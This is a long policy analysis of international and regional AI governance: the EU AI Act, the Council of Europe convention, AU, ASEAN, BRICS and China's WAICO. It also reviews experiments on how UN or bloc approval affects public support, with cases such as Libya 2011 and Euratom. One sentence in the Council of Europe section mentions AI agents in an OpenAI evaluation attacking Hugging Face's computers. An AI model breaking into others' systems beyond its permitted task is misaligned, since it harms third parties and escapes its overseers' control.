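The EU passed its AI Act without seeking outside permission, and the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as to European ones. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a dangerous model that is never released could fall largely outside it.

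The EU has supported UN work on AI without making its own law depend on it. None of its members requested a vote when the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. They were more divided over the Norwegian and Finnish call in September 2026. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, but the first list of signatories published by Finland's president has leaders from only eight of the 27 member states.

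Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the other nineteen. The Commission represents the EU abroad on most subjects, but the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, decides the EU's policy. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first, even though the memorandum was not legally binding. That ruling may not apply to the Call, which is a public appeal rather than an agreement with another government. But for the EU to join the institution the Call proposes, the Council would have to approve the treaty, probably with the European Parliament's consent. National parliaments might also have to ratify the treaty if it let inspectors enter sites that matter to national security.

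### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The EU, Britain and the United States signed early. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, observer states such as Australia, Canada and Mexico helped negotiate the text. Countries outside Europe may join, so the convention is regional mainly in its origin.

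The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August, citing the Council's treaty list, that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The low number of signatures is a little misleading, because the EU signed as a single party and its members have mostly left the matter to it. The lack of ratifications is more serious, because no one is obliged to apply the convention until it takes effect.

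Even in force it would demand little of a frontier developer. Governments must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government may either apply the same duties or choose other measures to address the risks. The convention has three exemptions:

- Matters of national defence fall outside it entirely.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international law.
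- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The last exemption would cover most training runs. It might not have covered the OpenAI evaluation from which agents attacked Hugging Face, since a test in which agents break into other people's computers can plausibly interfere with those people's rights. But the convention has no inspectors to check tests in advance and no fines for violations. Its parties would report to one another and discuss problems at a conference. The American government is unlikely to ratify the convention while it rejects global governance of AI.

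### The African Union

The African Union (AU) approved its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages each of the 55 members to write a national AI policy. It also plans joint work on skills, data, computing power and African languages, and on protecting people from harm. It seeks a stronger African voice in global AI governance, which is closer to seeking a seat in a world body than to pursuing regional self-sufficiency. Guey and colleagues gave the strategy their highest mark for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, and gave the EU's AI Act zero.

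Governments can legally ignore the strategy. A treaty would bind those that ratified it, but might take a very long time to come into force. The AU adopted its Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and it came into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification.

The AU has a quicker route in its Peace and Security Council, which has fifteen members and no vetoes. All AU members have promised by treaty to accept and carry out its decisions. In June 2024 the council asked the AU Commission, the AU's secretariat, to study AI's effects on peace and security and to work towards a common African position. It met on the subject again in March 2025. So far it has used its authority on AI to commission work from AU staff, and it did not order governments to permit or restrict any AI system at either meeting. This is a sensible start, since a common position would let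 55 governments bargain together at the UN.

For now, African governments mostly sign international AI initiatives individually. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa joined the Norwegian and Finnish call, and thirteen AU members have signed the agreement for China's new organisation, but none of these signatures commits the AU.

### ASEAN

ASEAN's ministers published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. It recommends practices for companies that design or use AI commercially, such as assessing risks before deployment and basing the level of human supervision on how likely and how severe harm would be. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guide, and governments may adopt as much of it as they like.

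In October 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, ASEAN leaders also backed an ASEAN AI Safety Network to share research and build expertise among members. The network could become the shared testing institute that small countries need, but it has no power to license a model or bar one from the market. ASEAN normally decides by consensus, so all members would have to agree to give it that power. This rule keeps members such as Vietnam and Singapore from imposing their preferences on each other, but it also leaves ASEAN with little authority.

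Neither instrument includes a call for a central mandate or an objection to one, and the members have backed different initiatives. Singapore signed the Norwegian and Finnish call and the American-led San Francisco Declaration. Seven others (Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam) signed the agreement for China's organisation. Thailand is not on that agreement's list of signatories. However, its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference that followed the first signing and asked for AI that would help fight online scams and human trafficking, according to Caixin Global (2026).

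### The Gulf states and Latin America

The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council share a customs union but no binding AI law, and they have differed in which international initiatives they joined. Bahrain signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Oman joined China's organisation. The United Arab Emirates signed both the call and the declaration. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were not among the first signatories of any of the three.

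The Emirates have the most to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that they joined Pax Silica, the coalition behind the declaration, at the start of 2026, and that a joint campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi is to use five gigawatts of power. That campus depends on American chips. It would also give the Emirates territorial control over computers that could train a frontier model, which most signatories of the call lack. If an inspectorate were ever created, the Emirates would be among its more important hosts.

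Latin American governments have no common AI law either. In Santiago in October 2023, ministers from the region declared their support for ethical AI and a regional AI council. A year later in Montevideo, they adopted a roadmap for cooperation. Both texts are political promises. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, could in theory set conditions for a large shared market, but its members disagree about far more basic matters. Brazil's leaders back UN governance of AI and signed the agreement for China's organisation, while Paraguay voted with the United States against appointing the UN's scientific panel. No Latin American leader was among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call.

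### APEC

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 members, including China, Russia and the United States. Its members make voluntary commitments by consensus, so it could not act as a regional authority. But it is one of the few forums where the United States and China negotiate the same text on AI.

Xi Jinping used APEC's 2025 summit in South Korea to promote a global AI body. The leaders adopted a joint five-year AI initiative, focused mainly on innovation, skills and infrastructure. Stan (2026) reports in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* that ministers meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, with China in the chair, adopted a statement setting out a framework for cooperation on AI development.

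Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory meetings, then announced on 17 November that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, but gave no details. He made the announcement before the leaders met on the following two days, and China, as host, had an incentive to describe the talks as a success. A consensus at APEC would show that both powers can accept some common language about safe use, but it would not authorise any measure or oblige either of them to take one.

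### BRICS and the centrality of the UN

BRICS began as a group of large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and has since admitted countries including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the core of a collective effort that would help developing countries gain access to the technology. They also insisted that governance respect national laws and sovereignty.

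A UN body could meet both demands by setting voluntary standards and paying for training, which would leave sovereignty intact. Inspecting data centres in Shenzhen or Bangalore would infringe sovereignty unless the host country agreed, and the statement did not offer that agreement. BRICS has no founding treaty and cannot bind its members, so the statement only endorses the UN as the place for talks. It does not support a central mandate that would allow a body to order a developer to stop.

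The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group whose members include China, Russia, India, Iran and several Central Asian states, took a similar position the same year. Its leaders supported a central role for the UN in decisions on AI, with "full" regard for members' priorities and laws, according to the text quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

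This position appeals to governments that distrust Washington, because the American and European groupings choose their own members. But BRICS members do not act as one on AI. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration sixteen months after Rio, while seven of the other members have joined China's project.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

That project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) and *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) both give that number of signatories.

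Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total of 37 matches the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counts sixteen signatories in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. It calls them all member states, but a country must ratify the agreement, not just sign it, to become a member. The agreement comes into force after three ratifications.

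Here too, governments signed individually. The RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from post-Soviet countries, welcomed WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as an important step towards balanced rules. Six of its members had signed, but its statement did not bind the others. In Europe, Serbia signed although it is applying to join the EU. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention.

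#### Purposes, powers and voting

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review, the founding agreement aims, among other things, to make AI more widely available, narrow the divide between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks together. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Members would use it to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, develop open-source systems, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a member.

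He suggests that WAICO could nonetheless produce binding principles without a further treaty, and that the UN would find them hard to ignore. That seems optimistic, because an international organisation can bind its members only if they have given it that power, and a mandate to "align" or "coordinate" rules usually leaves each government free to decline. WAICO's standards could still spread in practice, because a country that gets its models and training from China is likely to get its testing methods there too.

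All members sit on a Council, and a Secretariat supports it. The Council has a quorum when two-thirds of its members are present. It tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that thirteen votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but the number should be fourteen if nobody abstains, because the quorum would be twenty and two-thirds of twenty is slightly more than thirteen. If all 37 signatories were members, the number would be seventeen.

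He also worries that a single vote could be enough in an organisation of three members. That could happen only if one member stayed away and another abstained, since two members who both voted would have to agree. But he is right more broadly that WAICO could begin work with only three members and would then look more like a small bilateral project than a world organisation.

These rules give China no formal veto, so in that respect they are more equal than the Security Council's. China's influence would come from hosting the headquarters, supplying much of the technology and perhaps providing funding. Members pay contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, but the Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if it does not distort the organisation's aims. Members can leave with at least a year's notice.

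In June, Guey and colleagues gave the proposal one point out of five for its institutional structure, based on whether it had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement now supplies all five on paper. Their other finding holds up better. They concluded that no existing organisation both opened membership to every state, without a test of political values, and put development first. They argue that UN bodies are just as open but pair development with human rights.

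#### Support for the UN or competition with it

In 2025 China called the proposed WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. The WAICO agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But WAICO is independent of the UN, answers to its own Council, and need not wait for the UN before adopting a standard.

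Experts consulted for *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, disagree about how much this matters. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, sees WAICO as a parallel institution through which China can make state control of information look normal. He argues that it need not replace existing forums, because members can carry what they learn at WAICO into the UN. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it is a mistake to start from norms. She says WAICO mostly brings together things China already does with individual developing countries, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

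Blablová's reading fits the promises China made at the launch. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for thirty countries, Caixin Global reports. He also offered cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and other groupings. Governments that need forecasts and engineers will value these offers whatever they think of China's politics. The UN runs its own network for AI training, which China has joined, and Guterres has promised to propose a fund. A donor or a ministry with limited staff may have to choose between WAICO and the UN, so the two do compete for work and attention.

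They do not yet compete for a central mandate, because neither has one over AI developers. That could change if governments founded the institution that the Norwegian and Finnish call proposes. The 37 signatories of the WAICO agreement are nearly a fifth of the UN's members. They could help such an institution by bringing China's laboratories into a shared system of tests, or they could argue that their own organisation already handles the subject. The agreement permits either course. It would be a good early sign if WAICO accepted test methods that it did not write.

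### Governments that signed more than one text

Many of the governments that want a world institution have also joined a grouping led by one of the two great powers. The table shows only the first signatories of the call.

| Signatory | BRICS statement (July 2025) | WAICO agreement (July 2026) | Norwegian and Finnish call (September 2026) | San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
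| Australia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | No | No | Yes | Expected |
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes | Expected |
| European Commission | No | No | Yes | Expected |
| Sweden | No | No | No | Expected |

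The last four entries are based on the American forecast that Anews relayed, and it is unconfirmed whether the four signed. If the Commission did sign, that would again raise the question of whether the Council had approved, and it would not make the 27 national governments signatories.

None of the ten countries that signed in San Francisco had signed the WAICO agreement. China's organisation is open to every state, so the likelier reason is that governments that want American chips avoid joining a Chinese institution, and vice versa. The Norwegian and Finnish call attracted three countries from each side, perhaps because signing it requires so little and neither Washington nor Beijing controls it.

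Kazakhstan shows how a government can manage this. At the Shanghai conference in July, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia, Caixin Global reports. Two months later he signed the call for governments to explore an institution that could verify what AI developers do. The two positions are compatible because the offer commits him to cooperation and the call to an inquiry.

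These commitments would come into conflict if the proposed institution gained real powers. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would have to decide whether to support inspections of American laboratories over Washington's objections. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa would face the same choice about inspecting Chinese laboratories over Beijing's objections.

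## Whether central approval makes a measure more acceptable

Blocs and coalitions can do most of what they propose on AI without the UN's permission, but they may still want its approval. If thirty governments bar an unaudited model from their markets, their own voters have to do without it, and countries outside the group may call the group a cartel. Supporters of a central mandate expect a favourable UN vote to reduce objections from both. Political scientists have tested a similar idea since the late 1990s, mostly by asking people whether they would support a war. They have found that international approval usually raises support, though the approval doesn't always have to come from the UN.

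### Four explanations

Security Council approval may work as a signal because the members want different things, which makes it hard for a proposal to win nine votes and avoid a veto from any permanent member. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, describe two versions of this idea. Alexander Thompson argues that a state that submits its plans to such a body shows that its aims are limited. Terrence Chapman adds that people notice who agreed. They can be persuaded by support from a habitual opponent but learn little from its refusal, and they take an ally's refusal as a warning.

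Central approval may also raise support because people respect the law. Outside self-defence, only the UN Security Council can make a war against an unwilling state legal, so citizens who care about legality should be more willing to support a war the Council has approved. If so, UN approval can raise support in a way that no regional bloc's approval can. But this explanation applies to few AI measures, since most are already legal.

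A more practical explanation is that voters expect approval to bring help from other countries. Governments that approve an operation may send troops or money, so voters expect their own country to contribute less. For an AI embargo, the equivalent would be other countries giving up the same trade.

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, doubts that governments and citizens are looking for an independent judgment. He thinks they want political reassurance about what will happen if a state uses force. Everyone can learn from a Council decision whether other states are likely to see the action as crossing a line worth defending. The decision becomes a focal point, something people can coordinate around because they all know about it.

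Central approval could matter a great deal for AI by helping governments act together. Suppose fifteen governments would each bar an unaudited model, but only if at least ten others did too. All fifteen might wait indefinitely. A public UN vote naming the model would give each government a reason to expect the others to act, even if it provided no new information about the model. A coalition whose rules took effect only once enough members had joined could do the same without the UN.

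### What a sceptic's approval is worth

Suppose people think there is a 40 per cent chance that an embargo on a country with a risky training run is justified, and then learn how an international body voted on it. How far the vote should change their minds depends on how often that body approves justified measures and how often it approves unjustified ones.

| Body | Approves justified measures | Approves unjustified measures | Chance after approval | Chance after refusal |
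|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical body | 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% |
| Friendly bloc | 95% | 70% | 47.5% | 10% |
| Habitual opponent | 10% | 1% | 87% | 38% |

Suppose 40 of 100 such embargoes are justified. The sceptical body approves 24 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60, so 80 per cent of the embargoes it approves are justified. The friendly bloc approves 38 justified embargoes and 42 unjustified ones, so its approval raises the share that are justified only from 40 to 47.5 per cent.

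Unlike an approval, a refusal is stronger evidence when it comes from the friendly bloc. The habitual opponent refuses 36 of the justified embargoes and about 59 of the unjustified ones, so its refusal lowers the chance that an embargo is justified only slightly, to about 38 per cent. The friendly bloc refuses only 2 justified embargoes and 18 unjustified ones, so its refusal lowers the chance to 10 per cent.

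The number of member states does not by itself change the chance that an approved embargo is justified. If governments traded votes, so that a world body approved 60 per cent of both justified and unjustified embargoes, its approval would leave that chance at 40 per cent, even if all 193 UN members took part.

Whether a body counts as sceptical also depends on the target. If the members of Pax Silica declared a Chinese training run unsafe, outsiders could reasonably discount the verdict, because the United States, China's main rival, leads that group. The same verdict from China's World AI Cooperation Organization would be much more persuasive. For a training run in Texas, the reverse would be true. The Security Council includes both governments, so its approval of action against either country's developers would be very convincing, but also very rare. A veto cast to protect a national champion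 would be weak evidence that the run was safe.

### Experiments with approvals and vetoes

In most of these experiments, researchers describe an imaginary crisis, randomly change one detail, such as whether the UN approved, and compare the answers. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. Joint approval by the UN Security Council and NATO raised support by about 24 to 27 percentage points, according to a review in *Social Cues* (Chu, 2025). This approval had the most influence on people who valued international institutions and on those with little confidence in the president, who had more reason to want a second opinion. But the two approvals always came together, so the experiment could not show whether people cared about the UN's approval, NATO's or both.

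*An 'A' for Effort* (Tago and Ikeda, 2013) compared support in Japan for four versions of an American military action. In the first, the UN Security Council approved it unanimously. In the second, the Council approved it with Russia and China abstaining and four other members voting against. In the third, Russia and China vetoed it. In the fourth, the United States expected opposition and never asked for approval. Support was lowest for the fourth version and about equal for the other three. Tago and Ikeda concluded that governments get credit for seeking approval even when they fail to get it.

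Matsumura and Tago then varied who cast the veto. Their respondents read about a Middle Eastern government that was massacring protesters. The United States asked the Council to authorise a response and went ahead with a multinational force regardless of the outcome. The researchers analysed answers from 1,973 people in 2014 and 1,251 in 2018. The table shows the share who approved of the American action.

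| What happened at the Council | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All members supported it | 52% | 63% |
| Russia vetoed it | 51% | Not tested |
| China vetoed it | 48% | Not tested |
| Britain vetoed it | 41% | Not tested |
| France vetoed it | 38% | 45% |
| The United States withdrew its draft | 36% | 35% |

The two surveys used different internet panels, so comparisons within each year are more reliable than comparisons between years. The results fit Chapman's account well, since a Russian or Chinese veto made little difference, while a French or British one lowered support for the United States by more than ten points.

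These results fit the legal explanation less well. The war was equally illegal whichever country cast the veto, yet support fell much further when an ally cast it. The promise of help does not explain the results either, because the Council's decision hardly changed how expensive, long or bloody people expected the war to be. It did change whether they thought the war was legitimate and whether it served the international community or American interests.

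One result counts against the signal account. In 2018, Matsumura and Tago told some respondents that Russia and China rarely approve such resolutions. This should have made the two countries' approval a stronger signal, but support did not rise. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to bad news than to good news. Possibly, respondents already knew how Russia and China usually vote.

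Burden-sharing does affect public support when people hear about it directly. In *Coalitions of the willing?*, Johns and Davies (2014) showed 2,205 people in Britain a short newspaper story about sending troops to defend a threatened country. They varied whether the UN, NATO, the United States or nobody significant backed the mission, and whether British troops would make up 10 or 90 per cent of the force. UN backing raised support by 12 or 13 points compared with no significant backing, and so did the smaller British share. American backing alone made no statistically significant difference. A coalition that wants public support for an AI embargo might therefore gain as much by showing that others will carry the burden as by winning a UN vote.

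### The United Nations compared with regional organisations

Jonathan Chu tested the effects of UN and NATO approval separately. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, support for a humanitarian intervention was 26.4 points higher when NATO approved it and the UN Security Council opposed it than when both opposed it. Support was another 4.3 points higher when both approved, a difference that could be due to chance. When he asked 7,852 people in Japan, which is not in NATO, about an American intervention, he found a similar pattern. The Council's approval alone raised support by about 7 points and NATO's alone by about 16. Approval by both raised it no more than NATO's alone.

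Chu attributes this to identity: people want to know whether countries like their own accept an action because they care about belonging to that group and about their reputation within it. Americans who felt close to NATO's members responded more strongly to its approval than those who did not, though that comparison included only 408 people. He interprets the earlier Japanese experiment the same way, suggesting that respondents were influenced by Britain and France and discounted Russia and China.

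His best evidence for this view comes from Egypt, where he told 1,839 people how the Security Council, NATO and the Arab League had each judged an American intervention. Only the Arab League's approval had a statistically significant effect, of almost 6 points. The effect is modest, but it suggests that approval from the African Union or ASEAN might do more than the UN's to persuade people in those regions to accept an AI measure.

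Chu also tested the legal explanation directly. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 Americans could identify the Council as the only listed body able to authorise force. In a separate survey, he told some respondents that the intervention needed the Council's authorisation to be legal. This information lowered support when both organisations opposed the intervention, but had little effect when NATO approved. The evidence for the signal account was little stronger. Japanese respondents saw the Council as much more independent than NATO, but those who held that view did not respond significantly more to its approval.

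But the comparison may be a little unfair to the UN, because Chu's respondents who heard that only the Council approved also heard that the US's own allies in NATO were opposed. *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020) avoided this problem. It asked 2,017 Americans about a proposal by President Trump for a safe zone in Syria, telling some that the UN, NATO or both supported it and telling others nothing about either organisation. Each of the three kinds of support made people more favourable than no mention of either, with no significant difference among the three. NATO did no better than the UN even though the NATO groups were also told that the alliance would send troops, which gave it an extra advantage.

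The two experiments had different results on whether NATO's approval counts for more than the UN's, but neither found that people needed the UN's approval once a friendly organisation had given its own. Elected politicians may feel the same. In a survey for Chu, YouGov asked 103 British members of parliament whether they would be more likely to support an intervention approved only by NATO or one approved only by the UN Security Council. 47 per cent chose NATO, 21 per cent chose the Council, and the rest did not know.

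### From war to AI

Most of this research is about military force, which few AI measures involve. An experiment on women's rights in Pakistan is closer to ordinary policy. In *United Nations Endorsement & Support for Human Rights*, Anjum, Chilton and Usman (2016) told randomly selected people that the UN had endorsed a set of reforms. They supported the reforms more than people who were not told, and were more willing to help bring them about. But the endorsement had no effect on people who did not already have confidence in the UN.

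OpenGlobalRights' *Using experiments to improve women’s rights in Pakistan* explains that the team interviewed 614 people in person between December 2014 and January 2015, and that concern for its own safety affected whom it could recruit. The result may therefore not hold for Pakistan as a whole, but it suggests that a UN endorsement of an AI rule would probably strengthen support among people who like the UN and do little to win over voters who share Trump's dislike of it.

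Distrust of a national leader can have a similar effect. In the Syria experiment, 56 per cent of respondents had no confidence at all in Trump, and neither the UN's approval nor NATO's changed their views. Grieco and his co-authors had found in 2011 that people with little confidence in the president were especially open to a second opinion. By 2017, many Americans may have disliked the president too much to care who agreed with him. AI safety could run into the same problem if voters treat it as one party's cause.

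In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A European AI rule would therefore probably meet with more goodwill abroad than an American or Chinese one. But Pew did not test the same measure with different approving bodies, so the figures cannot show whether the UN's approval would make people more willing to give up a useful model.

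Direct questions about the UN probably exaggerate its influence. Johns and Davies also asked their British respondents outright when military action was acceptable. Acceptance was about 40 points higher for a UN operation than for Britain acting alone, roughly three times the effect of UN backing in their newspaper story. People give less weight to who approved when they have other details to consider, so a poll in which a large majority wants the UN to oversee AI may overstate how much UN approval matters. Americans also seem to respond less to international organisations on trade than on war, and a market-access condition is closer to trade.

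In the Japanese experiments, a failed attempt to win the Council's approval did almost no harm when Russia or China cast the veto. In LSE's *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015), Tago concludes that the United States could win more foreign support by being vetoed than by bypassing the Council, and that the UN process matters more to the Japanese public than the number of countries in the coalition. A regional bloc planning an AI embargo could therefore gain some acceptance abroad by taking its case to the Council, even if it expected a veto.

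The bloc would have to word its request carefully because, as in 1960, asking for approval could imply that the embargo needed it. It could instead invite the Council to endorse the embargo and state that the embargo does not require authorisation. The bloc should also be prepared to put the draft to a vote, since the withdrawn draft did worst in both of Matsumura and Tago's surveys. A veto by a friendly state would also be damaging, so the EU, for example, would first want to be sure that Britain would not veto the draft.

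Governments have to accept AI measures as well, and the evidence about governments is thinner. Matsumura and Tago point to Turkey, which let an American-led coalition use its territory against Iraq in 1991, when the UN Security Council had authorised the war, but refused in 2003, when it had not. The Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour in 2003, but 19 abstentions left the motion short of the majority it needed. UN approval could easily have changed enough votes to pass it. But Turkey also worried about what a war would do to the Kurdish regions on its border, so the case does not prove that approval would have been decisive.

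A government deciding whether to join an AI embargo would face similar pressures. It would want to know whether the measure was justified, whether Washington or Beijing would retaliate, and how many other countries would take part. Voeten's explanation seems the most useful here, because a Council vote would show that neither power was prepared to block the embargo, and smaller countries would then have less to fear from joining. A regional endorsement cannot offer that reassurance unless the bloc is large enough to protect its members from retaliation. Governments risked almost nothing by endorsing the Norwegian and Finnish call, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would join an embargo.

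None of the experiments included companies as respondents. A developer's directors may not care whether the public finds a testing rule legitimate, as long as customers keep buying, but they will care whether they and their competitors have to obey it. UN approval would matter to them mainly if it led many governments to write the same test into law, so that no rival could win sales by skipping it.

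## How regional blocs have treated central authority in the past

Survey experiments show how people react to an imaginary UN vote, but regional organisations have responded to real ones, in roughly four ways. Some have endorsed or even requested central action. Others have accepted central supervision but kept their own inspectors between the central body and their members. Several have acted first and left the central body to respond. A few have refused to carry out a central decision, or set conditions for doing so.

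The cases below are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often each response occurs. Historians and lawyers write about disputes. The EU usually writes Security Council sanctions into its own law within weeks, and hardly anyone studies those episodes. The cases can still suggest why a bloc chose one response over another.

### Endorsing: the Arab League and Libya

In February 2011 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, used his army against an uprising. Libya belonged to both the Arab League and the African Union, and in March the two organisations gave the Security Council conflicting advice within three days of each other.

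At a meeting of heads of state on 10 March, the African Union (2011) condemned the violence but rejected "any foreign military intervention, whatever its form". It proposed its own plan, which it later called a roadmap, to end the fighting, deliver humanitarian aid, protect foreigners and bring about political reform. The presidents of Mauritania, Congo, Mali, South Africa and Uganda were to negotiate with both sides.

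The Arab League's ministers met in Cairo on 12 March 2011. They had suspended Gaddafi's government and kept its delegation out of the meeting, according to MEED's *Regional body asks UN impose restrictions*. The ministers adopted a resolution asking the UN Security Council to impose a no-fly zone on Libyan military aircraft immediately and to create safe havens. They also rejected all foreign intervention, although enforcing a no-fly zone seems to require it. The League's UN observer, Yahya Mahmassani, sent the resolution to the Council with his *Letter dated 14 March 2011 from the Permanent Observer* (2011). Only Syria and Algeria did not support the request, according to PBS NewsHour's *Arab League Backs No-Fly Zone in Libya* (2011).

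The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of occupying the country. The United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011), includes an unusually frank explanation from China's ambassador, Li Baodong. He said he had serious difficulty with the text but did not block it because China attached great importance to the requests of the Arab League and the African Union. This is good evidence that a bloc's opinion can hold back a veto, though the African Union had not asked for such measures.

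Three African Union members, Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa, voted for the resolution despite the bloc's opposition. It needed nine votes and would have failed if the three had abstained.

The League's request also helped in Europe. EU leaders had said on 11 March that they would consider all necessary options if there was a clear need, a legal basis and regional support, according to the African Union's *Report of the Chairperson of the Commission* (2011). The League gave its support a day later, and the Council provided the legal basis.

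The African Union's negotiators planned to fly to Libya on 20 March, but Resolution 1973 had closed the airspace, and they could not get permission. They reached Tripoli and Benghazi three weeks later. Gaddafi accepted their roadmap, but the rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave. NATO, which had taken command of the air campaign on 31 March, kept bombing until the rebels had won. The African Union's *Full communiqué of the 291st Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* still called for a political solution in late August, after the rebels had entered Tripoli.

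Even the Arab League did not get quite what it had asked for. Brazil's ambassador pointed out at the vote that the resolution went beyond the League's request. Once the bombing began, the League's secretary-general, Amr Moussa, complained that it differed from the no-fly zone his members had wanted, although he soon reaffirmed his support for the resolution. A bloc's endorsement can help central action pass, but the bloc then has little say over how other states use the permission.

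A regional bloc's request also does not guarantee that the Security Council will act. In February 2012, thirteen Council members voted for a draft resolution backing the Arab League's plan for a political transition in Syria, but Russia and China vetoed it. Both governments thought NATO had interpreted its mandate in Libya too broadly, which probably made them less willing to defer to the League a second time.

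### Standing between: Euratom's inspectors

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1958 and gave it its own inspectors. The United States agreed to let Euratom carry out its own inspections because President Eisenhower and his secretary of state wanted European integration to succeed. Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the IAEA, fought the decision. He thought self-inspection undermined his agency and expected other regions to demand the same.

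The dispute returned in 1968 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to a history of the negotiations from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the West German and Italian governments had doubts about inspectors from outside Euratom, who might include Soviet citizens, and also wondered whether to give up the right to nuclear weapons at all. A demand for regional inspectors can therefore come from a reasonable fear of spying, a wish to keep a forbidden option open, or both, and a central body cannot easily tell which.

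The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed states to make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. David Fischer explained in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, written for the IAEA at the time, that Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but said they would ratify it only after a satisfactory deal with the agency. France, which had nuclear weapons and stayed outside the treaty, wanted an exemption from Euratom's inspections before it would let talks begin, because it feared that the IAEA would gain influence over French plants through Euratom. The talks started in November 1971 and took seven rounds.

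The result was the *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), Euratom and the IAEA. Inspection under it works as follows:

1. Plant operators report their nuclear material to Euratom, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA an update every month.
2. The two organisations jointly examine the design of each plant.
3. Euratom's inspectors carry out routine inspections. IAEA inspectors attend some of these and simply observe where that is enough.
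4. The IAEA takes independent measurements to test Euratom's findings, and reaches its own conclusion about whether any material is missing.

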